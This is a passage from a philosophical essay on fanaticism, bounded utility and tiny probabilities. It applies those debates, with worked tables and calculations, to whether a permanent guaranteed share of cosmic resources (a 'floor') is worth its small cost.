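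Russell adapts a proof that the principle contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. Let W be a St. Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives, depending on when a coin first lands heads. Let X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that two copies of W, one here and one far away, are better than X here and Y there. But an extra coin lets us arrange the results like this:

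| Extra coin | First heads in W | X | Y | X + Y | Two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | toss 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | toss 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads | toss 3 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails | toss 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | toss 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | toss 3 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The pattern continues forever. X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so they can't be worse.

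A fanatic can limit separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The limited principle is consistent with dominance and still supports her conclusion. It would also cover the floor in the ratio test, which has only a few outcomes. Russell worries that our reasons for believing the limited principle, such as the thought that distant events are irrelevant, support the unlimited principle equally well, and the unlimited principle is false if only the number of lives matters.

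We can keep separability in full by denying that numbers are all that matter. In Russell's simplest model, nearby value and distant value have separate ceilings and are added together, so no improvement far away can make up for a large enough loss nearby. This model isn't fanatical, but it doesn't by itself reduce the value lost to floors. If each of 20 billion galaxies had its own ceiling, emptying 20 would again lose a billionth of the total.

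The Indus Valley argument has a similar weakness. It assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, then it is no better now. Fanatics break this rule too. Suppose a fanatic has a St. Petersburg game that is slightly better than a second, independent one. Once she plays her game, it will yield some finite number of lives, and she will wish she had the other, unplayed game instead. She knows in advance that this will happen whatever the result, yet she rightly prefers her own game now.

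The central argument for bounded utility is one that Russell adapts from his work with Yoaav Isaacs. It concerns a person who can take an option, leave it, or take it only if further information shows that taking it is at least as good. The last policy should never be worse than leaving the option, since it uses more information, but it can be worse if utility is unbounded. Expected utility with a bound avoids this problem and also satisfies dominance. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, notes that Russell and Isaacs's arguments strictly support only a weaker condition, which lets some goods outrank others absolutely as long as goods of the same rank have a bound. He also cites Zachary Goodsell, who constructs a consistent theory with unbounded utility that keeps many of the usual principles but gives up the version of independence that covers infinitely many cases.

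Russell thinks fanaticism is still consistent but has lost the elegance that made it attractive, and that some bounded theories now have that elegance. He doesn't say which side is right.

### A chance of infinite value

Beckstead and Thomas think recklessness also leads to a stranger preference, for any chance of infinite value over any finite good. For any sure finite good, a reckless person would rather have a tiny chance of some large enough finite prize, and an infinite prize at the same chance must be at least as good. With one more plausible assumption, she will always prefer the option with the higher chance of infinite value, whatever happens to finite goods. In their example, our descendants are nearly certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. They must divide their resources between a finite utopia and research into infinite value. If they are reckless, they keep putting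 resources into the research even as they grow more certain that it will fail.

This hardly affects the ratio test. Suppose infinite value is possible only in a good future, and that people there have a chance q of finding it. Without the floor, the overall chance of finding it is p × q. If people's chance of success is proportional to their resources, the floor changes the overall chance to (p + d) × (1 − f) × q. The floor is then worth adopting if (p + d)(1 − f) > p, as before. If the last galaxies add less to the search than the first, the floor is easier to justify.

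Other verdicts do change. An ordinary total utilitarian would give two stars to support ten billion people, even if this had no effect on the odds of a good future. Someone who cares first about infinite value would refuse them a single star if losing it reduced q at all. Beckstead and Thomas hope that, in practice, whatever helps civilisation flourish also gives it the best chance of infinite value. But they point out that the reasons would still be odd. The main objection to a disaster would be that it lowered the chance of finding infinite value, and the deaths would be a minor consideration.

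### How far to trust the intuition

The arguments for fanaticism conflict with the intuition that nobody should trade a very good future for a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of a better one. Wilkinson discounts this intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with one of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clearly mistakes, but they involve probabilities that matter on any theory, so they don't show that ignoring a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance is a mistake. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better reason to doubt the intuition, which is that we can't really imagine the prize and can't help suspecting a trick.

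Wilkinson also answers two arguments for ignoring small probabilities. Smith argues that no practical rule can require perfect precision, so the rule that we may ignore outcomes with no chance of happening must also cover outcomes with almost none. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of its own, and then another, until we could ignore everything. Monton argues that maximising expected value works well only over many repetitions, and that each of us lives only once. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, so the repetitions do occur. This reply is fair for donations but weaker for a permanent floor, unless many other civilisations face the same choice.

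The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes treating decision theory as an optional tool. A person could then use expected value for insurance and vaccines but not for Dyson's Wager, without having to supply a replacement theory. This would explain why people can reason well about ordinary risks and still refuse to go along with the devil to the end. But someone who sets the tool aside for a 0.001% gamble needs some reason to use it for a floor that changes the odds by one in a hundred million, which is an even smaller probability.

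### Small chances and small changes

Tarsney supplies such a reason, though that was not his aim. Real decisions rarely set a certainty against a tiny chance, as the standard examples do. If a voter stays at home, her candidate still has a middling chance of winning, and her vote would raise that chance very slightly. Likewise, a floor shifts a very small amount of probability from a bad future to a good one. Refusing the floor brings a modest gain of 20 more galaxies if the future goes well.

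Tarsney thinks people who dislike fanaticism will dislike these cases just as much. To satisfy them fully, a theory would have to name some sure improvement, and some small probability, such that the improvement is always better than shifting that much probability from one outcome to another, however far apart the outcomes are. He proves that no theory can do this and also satisfy three very weak conditions:

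- preferences never run in a circle
- a certain outcome is preferable to a certain worse one
- every outcome could be at least slightly better

A version with three equally likely states shows how the proof works. Each trade adds one unit in every state and then takes four units from one of them.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
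| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

She ends up worse off in every state. A chance of one in three isn't tiny, but the same construction works with 100 million states. Suppose someone would always prefer 20 more galaxies for certain to a change of one in 100 million in the odds. She could start with a guaranteed 2,000,000,020 galaxies, make 100 million trades, each of which she prefers to make, and finish with a guaranteed 2,000,000,000. No outcome in the sequence involves more than four billion galaxies, so they all fit within the reachable universe.

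She might reply that nobody will ever offer her 100 million trades. Tarsney accepts that such a long circle is hard to exploit, but still considers it a serious drawback. She could instead treat all sufficiently good futures as equally desirable, such as all those better than a trillion long and happy lives. Then it wouldn't matter to her, even as a tie-breaker, whether a future that good became better still.

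The usual theories for avoiding fanaticism don't have these cyclic preferences, so they can't always favour the sure improvement. Someone with a bounded utility function who already expects a very good future will give up a sure benefit for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, because the benefit would add almost nothing when utility is already near its upper bound. Tail discounting gives nearly the same results as expected value when the odds are close to even. Tarsney describes a rule that always resists small shifts and would reject the floor, but it has cyclic preferences. The rule compares two options percentile by percentile, from the worst results to the best, and ignores an advantage that covers too few percentiles.

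He recommends a middle position: rationality requires neither fanatical preferences nor the opposite. A person may have no preference between 20 guaranteed galaxies and a slight improvement in the odds. She may choose the galaxies, provided she treats each choice as binding and stops before a series of choices leaves her worse off for certain. A civilisation could reject one floor on these terms, but it couldn't keep rejecting similar safeguards for ever without contradicting itself.

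### Being unsure about fanaticism

A person may reasonably give some credence to fanaticism and some to a bounded view. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this alone can make her a fanatic. Suppose that she and every theory she takes seriously each rank gambles by the expectation of a utility function, and that she follows the theories whenever they all agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with every weight above zero. If one function in the sum has no upper limit, the sum has none either, so she is a fanatic however small that theory's weight. Normalising the theories' utility functions doesn't help, because it changes the weights but keeps them all above zero.

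The result is less alarming for a floor than it sounds. Fanaticism implies that some prize would be large enough to tempt her, but our universe may not contain one that large. On the common-unit comparison, suppose her credence in the total view is one in ten trillion and the floor leaves the odds of a good future unchanged. Her expected loss on the total view is 10⁻¹³ × 2 × 10²² = 2 × 10⁹ lives, and her gain on the bounded view is 10¹⁰. She therefore accepts the floor, even though she is a fanatic by definition, and would reject it only if the universe were more than five times as large.

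The same problem arises if she is unsure about the decision rules themselves. She might score each option under expected value and under a bounded alternative, then average the scores by her credence in each rule. If the stakes are large enough, the unbounded rule determines the result. But this procedure itself relies on expected value, so someone who doubts expected value has little reason to accept it. If she looks for a neutral rule for weighing rules, she may be unsure about that one too.

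She can stop the regress by denying that any such rule applies. Beckstead and Thomas mention Brian Weatherson, who is among the philosophers who hold that what we ought to do may depend on which theory is true and not on how confident we are in each. On this view, her uncertainty doesn't support fanaticism, but it doesn't help her decide what to do either. If the total view is true, she should refuse a floor that has no effect on the odds, even if she has excellent reasons to think the total view false. She can also avoid fanaticism by following the theory she finds most credible, but she would then ignore a rival in which she might have 49% credence. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to bargaining either, because bargaining doesn't rank options by a fixed utility function.

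So uncertainty supports fanaticism only if we treat doubts about values in the same way as doubts about facts. Beckstead and Thomas present this as a problem for that approach as much as an argument for recklessness, which seems right. Convenience in ordinary cases is not enough reason to accept a rule that lets any theory with non-zero credence determine our choices once the stakes are large enough.

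### Which verdicts depend on the dispute

The views differ less about floors than about the gambles philosophers use to test those views. The table assumes a 50% chance of a good future and uses Buffon's threshold as the cutoff for those who ignore small probabilities.

| | 0.001% gamble on a near-best future | Floor that raises the odds by 10⁻⁸ | Floor that leaves the odds unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
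| Total view, expected value | take | accept | refuse |
| Total view, tail discounting | refuse | accept | refuse |
| Total view, ignoring advantages in too few percentiles | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Total view, Tarsney's middle position | may do either | may do either | refuse |
| Low ceiling on value | refuse | accept | accept, if the recipients' gain still counts |

In the middle column, only one theory requires us to refuse, and it has circular preferences. So someone can accept this floor without deciding whether Wilkinson is right about Dyson's Wager.

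If the floor leaves the odds unchanged, every theory in the table that keeps the total view implies that we should reject the floor, including theories that ignore small probabilities. Only a limit on value itself reduces the loss.

Further proofs of inconsistency are unlikely to settle the matter, because they show what each side must give up, and both sides already know that they must give up something. A fanatic would have a stronger case if she could explain why principles such as separability should hold for finitely many outcomes but fail for infinitely many. Her opponent needs an independent reason to think that value levels off, one that would persuade someone who had never heard of the devil's tickets. The saturation view's appeal to variety is an attempt to give such a reason. If it succeeded, it could also change the verdict on a floor that doesn't improve the odds, which no theory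 about small probabilities can do.

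## Whether effects of one part in a billion can be estimated

Any real guarantee would slightly change the probability of a good future, so a floor that leaves it exactly the same is an artificial case. If that probability starts at 50%, the rise d must exceed 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the total view to make up for losing a billionth of cosmic value. Nobody could detect a change that small. An experimenter would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ civilisations that adopted the floor, and as many that didn't, to bring the standard error of the comparison down to the size of the effect. For a change of one percentage point, she would need 5,000 of each. (The calculations about floors in this section are again illustrations and don't come from the cited works.)

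The foreclosed fraction looks easier to estimate, because drafters could limit the floor to 20 galaxies, but that cap wouldn't limit how much a badly worded ban might foreclose.

### The average foreclosed fraction

Suppose the drafters are almost certain that f is a billionth. There is a one-in-a-million chance that they have specified the floor badly, perhaps with a ban that turns out to cover something very valuable, and in that case f is 0.1. The likeliest value is still a billionth, but the expected value is

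0.999999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

On the total view, value falls in proportion to f, so the ratio test uses this average. The break-even probability rises about a hundredfold, and 99% of the expected loss comes from the possibility of a mistake that the drafters are almost sure they have avoided.

| Chance of a mistake that loses a tenth of cosmic value | Expected f | Equivalent in galaxies | Break-even probability |
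|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10⁻⁹ | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| one in a billion | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 22 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| one in a million | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | about 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| one in a thousand | 10⁻⁴ | 2 million | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| one in a hundred | 10⁻³ | 20 million | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The floor that raises the odds by 10⁻⁸ passed the ratio test easily when f was a billionth, but it fails on the third row. The 20 galaxies are the larger part of the expected loss only if the chance of a mistake this bad is below one in 100 million, and it is hard to be that sure of any legal text. Ignoring improbable states would remove a one-in-a-million mistake from the calculation, but cutting off the tails would not, because a future with nine tenths of V lies between the worst outcome and the best.

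Several features of the nightwatchman proposal are meant to reduce this risk. Forethought suggests building nightwatchmen to different designs that all enforce the same code, so that no single bug disables them all. But more designs also make a flawed one more likely, and a single flaw might let one star system destroy everything within its reach. If each design has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal flaw, a thousand designs have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of at least one. The proposal also lets legitimate authorities update the code, which would help correct mistakes but might also help someone corrupt it. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman could enforce only its narrow code. That condition seems right, and it concerns the tail of f much more than the resources needed to run the nightwatchmen.

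The expected fraction could also be negative. Without rules on expansion, settlers might burn much of a star's energy to launch faster probes and claim resources before their rivals. If a code gave up a billionth of cosmic value but kept settlers from wasting a millionth, a total utilitarian should accept it even if it didn't change the odds. Forethought is unsure how large the waste would be, since nobody knows how quickly settlers could harvest a star.

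### Ordinary benefits and minute ones

An advocate of a floor that uses few resources might claim that it would lower by one percentage point the risk of a catastrophic conflict over who gets what. Or she might say only that nobody can rule out a benefit of one in a billion, and that one in a billion is enough. The two arguments need very different evidence, though they can sound alike.

A rise of one percentage point is 20 million times the break-even probability for a well-drafted floor. If the advocate has overestimated the effect a thousandfold, the true effect is still 20,000 times the break-even probability. Even a carelessly drafted floor can be worthwhile, because on the total view a one-point rise would justify an expected f of about 2%, which allows almost a one in five chance of losing a tenth of cosmic value. Her argument also doesn't depend on fanaticism, since one in a hundred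 is a hundred times Buffon's threshold and people insure their houses against smaller risks.

Nobody can rule out a one-in-a-billion chance that a floor saves the future, or a one-in-a-billion chance that it ruins it. If these chances are equal, they cancel, leaving only the loss of the floor's 20 galaxies. Showing that a benefit is possible is therefore not enough. The advocate has to show that the chance of saving the future is larger than the chance of ruining it by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If both are around one in a million, she would need to know them to within about 0.05% of their size.

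Ordinary-sized effects can also go either way. Suppose a floor will raise or lower the chance of a good future by one percentage point, and she is 55% confident that it will raise it. The expected gain is a tenth of a percentage point, two million times the break-even probability. If she is only 45% confident, the expected loss is just as large. The billionth would change her decision only if her confidence lay between 50% and 50.0000025%. When effects of this size are possible, her decision depends almost entirely on whether the floor is more likely to help or to harm, and hardly at all on how little it requires.

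### Whether guarantees reduce conflict

There seems to be no published estimate of how far a long-term guaranteed share would reduce conflict over advanced AI or space, only plausible mechanisms. Forethought suggests that credible promises to share benefits could make other countries feel less need to race. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes AI 2040, which appeared in July, as a plan to slow research, force more transparency from AI labs and spread power across more companies and countries. We can't tell from either idea how large d would be for a floor.

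The mechanism makes sense for large shares, such as a fifth of the world's power, but a fifth is 200 million times as much as a billionth. A government that might lose a race could well prefer a guaranteed fifth to a one in five chance of all the power. It would have to strike the deal early, because a clear winner no longer has a reason to share.

How much a guaranteed billionth of the universe reduces the incentive to fight depends heavily on what people want. We can measure that incentive as the gap in value between winning everything and losing, which is 1 without a guarantee. If the loser keeps a billionth, the gap falls to 0.999999999 for someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity. It falls to 0.5 for the quickly satisfied view in the bargaining example, which achieves half its possible value with that share. The guarantee would therefore mostly calm people who want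 little, and would have almost no effect on the ambitious, who seem more likely to start a fight.

A guaranteed minimum could even encourage war. Imagine a ruler who already has 0.6 of the value he could hope for and an even chance of winning a war. If defeat leaves him with nothing, war is worth 0.5 to him and he prefers peace. If he is guaranteed half the possible value after a defeat, war is worth 0.75 and he prefers to fight. Drafters could exclude aggressors from the guarantee, but it would then be less reassuring to anyone who expects the victors to decide who the aggressor was. A minimum also doesn't stop people from competing for everything above it. If they expect all holdings to become permanent on a certain date, they have a strong reason to grab as much as possible beforehand.

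Research on welfare payments, or on power-sharing after civil wars, might provide a rough comparison, but the parties to those arrangements could usually renegotiate, and far less was at stake than the division of galaxies. A one-point reduction in risk is therefore a guess. A well-drafted floor would still be worth favouring if the true figure were a hundredth of that. But anyone who thinks guarantees embolden more people than they calm should oppose it, and no available evidence would show that they were wrong.

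The case for a floor that stops reckless colonies doesn't depend on this psychology. Suppose physics allows a civilisation to trigger false vacuum decay, which would destroy all matter inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If each of 2 × 10²¹ stars had a one in 10²¹ chance of producing such a disaster, there would be two on average, and an 86% chance of at least one. Forethought calls some failure of this general kind a statistical inevitability across billions of galaxies. Someone with 1% credence that physics allows it, who thought enforcement had an even chance of working, would estimate that the floor reduces the chance of disaster by a few tenths of a percentage point. This is the strongest argument for an ordinary-sized effect, but it comes from a proposal for heavy surveillance, and a minimum income would not prevent such disasters.

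### How long an effect lasts

Even a large effect on this century matters to cosmic value only if it persists. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) examines the worry that such effects won't persist, or that we can't tell which ones will. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that we could learn from.

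His example is a grant of $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would turn it into about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to spend it on reducing existential risk. To find a cautious lower bound on that effect, Tarsney assumes that if humanity did nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving them by at least one percentage point. The grant buys 20,000 hours of work out of about 10¹⁶, or two trillionths of the total, so it raises the chance by

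2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The benefit then fades. In each later year there is some chance of a "nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. Civilisation might have died out anyway, or another intelligent species might have taken its place. If such events occur at a rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt), and the expected benefit of the grant is

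d × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where d is the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and v(t) is the yearly value of a surviving civilisation. If people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, v grows roughly with the cube of time. If they stay near the Sun, it is constant. The results, as multiples of the benefit from public health, are:

| Average time between nullifying events | Civilisation settles space | Civilisation stays near the Sun |
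|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

With space settlement, reducing existential risk is the better option if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. Without settlement, r must be below 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years, which would be hard for a civilisation around one star to achieve.

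Uncertainty about these figures helps the long-term option, because the payoff in the favourable cases is so much larger than in the others. Tarsney thinks we should give at least one chance in a thousand to space settlement and, given settlement, one in a thousand to a rate of no more than one event per million years. Those probabilities are enough to make the grant 47 times as good as public health. Adding small chances of very fast ships and vast numbers of simulated minds makes it 160 billion times as good. But the advantage may then depend on a set of assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and he admits that this looks fanatical. On more optimistic figures, the probabilities involved could be ten billion times larger.

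If a floor's benefit and cost fade at the same rate, the fading cancels out of the ratio test, but the rates may differ. Tarsney expects changes to institutions to be easier to undo than extinction. If a floor prevented extinction this century and people later repealed it, it would have a lasting benefit and a temporary cost. In the range where settling the Milky Way supplies most of the value, the integral is proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the rate of fading. If the cost fades at ten times the rate of the benefit, the expected cost is therefore 10,000 times smaller than if both faded at the benefit's rate, and a billionth becomes a tenth of a trillionth.

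This is a quantitative reason to give guarantees an expiry date, and Forethought also advises making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Even the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, and Forethought thinks most lives might come after that. The advantage disappears if the floor's benefit ends when the floor does, as with protection against cruelty in distant colonies. An expiry date might also weaken the reassurance that was supposed to stop people fighting.

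Tarsney derived his lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ by dividing a guess of ordinary size, one percentage point. Nobody observed an effect that small. Other published estimates he cites were derived similarly, and imply effects between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁷ for the same million dollars. He warns against taking any of them too seriously. Together with his lower bound, they span a factor of five million, and the floor's break-even probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ lies inside that range.

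Dividing the effect of a larger effort is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a million dollars, because the money is a small part of that effort and the other parts are much like it. A floor is a single decision that isn't part of a larger programme whose effect could be divided, so an advocate who puts its effect at one in a billion has probably just chosen a small number.

### Cluelessness

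Every act has consequences that nobody can foresee, and some philosophers conclude from this that we are clueless about what to do. Greaves's *Cluelessness* separates simple sources of this problem from complex ones.

One of the people born because of a floor might be a tyrant. Unforeseeable effects like this may not cancel out in fact. If a trillion independent effects each add or subtract one unit with equal probability, their expected total is zero, but a typical total is about a million in one direction or the other. Still, we have no more reason to expect a tyrant with the floor than without it, so the possibility doesn't change the floor's expected value. Greaves defends this sort of reasoning from indifference and considers simple cases like this one unproblematic. If this is right, a floor's opponents can't dismiss it merely because its unforeseeable side effects will be far larger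 than a billionth.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. A guaranteed floor might make a race less intense or embolden an aggressor. It might protect people from destitution or lock in a moral error for a billion years. These possibilities aren't symmetric, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify assuming that they cancel out.

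One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Tarsney doesn't use this approach, but refers to work on it by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Suppose we know from the evidence only that a floor would change the chance of a good future by between minus one and plus two percentage points. On a permissive rule that Mogensen considers, an option is acceptable unless some other option is better on every probability in the range, so we may either accept or refuse the floor. It makes no difference that the floor requires a sacrifice of only a billionth. Refusing would still be acceptable if the floor required no sacrifice, because it would be worse than nothing at the bottom of the range, and accepting would still be acceptable if the sacrifice were a million times larger.

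An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, collects some replies to Mogensen's paper *Maximal Cluelessness*. One reply is that the same argument would seem to apply to self-interest, yet its author does not intend to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. This is a good answer to the claim that we are clueless about everything, but it gives less support to estimates of what floors would achieve, since we know a great deal about traffic and very little about permanent guarantees.

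Another reply is that there are strong arguments for single-number credences, and that even someone with wide ranges will have average estimates that differ between problems. This may be true, but a precise number can still be unstable. Forethought reports that MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He moved closer to 10% after encountering some new arguments, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further. Revising an estimate in response to arguments is reasonable, but the move from 1% to 5% alone is 40 million times as large as one part in a billion, which suggests that the ninth decimal place of any such estimate means very little.

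We could also leave out whatever we can't estimate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this using the idea of an epistemic regime, a period in which the future resembles the past enough for long-run trends to guide policy. The model assumes that expected welfare after the regime ends doesn't depend on the policy in question, so that welfare drops out of the comparison. If the chance of leaving the regime were 2% a year, effects a century away would get a weight of 13%, and effects a thousand years away a weight of about two billionths. The calculation would then leave out the 20 galaxies and most of the reason for preventing extinction. This may be a sensible way to compare science budgets, but a floor is meant to govern what happens after the regime ends, and the model assumes away any effect the floor would have then.

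### The same test for objections to floors

People who oppose a floor because it wastes 20 galaxies are also relying on a minute effect. On the total view, the 2 × 10²² missing people are decisive only if the floor raises the odds of a good future by less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and no one has grounds for believing that. A real guarantee would change laws, alliances and expectations, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if these changes balanced to nine decimal places. Tarsney similarly doubts the idea that the good and bad in humanity's future might cancel almost exactly. Opponents can still argue that the net effect is negative, but then the galaxies are no longer their main reason.

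Better objections concern effects of ordinary size. Forethought notes that a majority could ban activities that it values little but a minority values highly. If there were a 1% chance that a floor included such a ban, and the ban would lose a tenth of cosmic value, that risk would outweigh any increase in the odds of a good future smaller than 0.05 percentage points. The enforcer is a larger worry, because anyone strong enough to guarantee everyone's share could also take it. Forethought would not trust any present government with a nightwatchman's powers. If there were a 1% chance that the enforcer turned a good future into a worthless one, the floor would need to raise the odds of a good future by about half a percentage point to compensate.

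We can't weigh the objection that a guarantee closes off options without knowing which options would be lost. Forethought lists open options among the conditions for a viatopia, along with the ability to avoid war and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn good institutions. A war over resources could close off far more options than a minimal guarantee would. If the options lost are the uses of 20 galaxies, the objection again has very little weight, but it may be very serious if they include a whole way of life that the drafters failed to imagine.

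*On owning galaxies* questions whether property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. This doubt matters less than it seems to. If a floor has a 90% chance of lapsing before it does anything, its expected benefit and expected loss both fall to a tenth, so the result of the ratio test does not change. The doubt matters more if people rely on the guarantee before it fails. They might give up weapons or a seat in government in exchange for a share that nobody later honours. The floor would then have made a good future less likely without using any cosmic resources.
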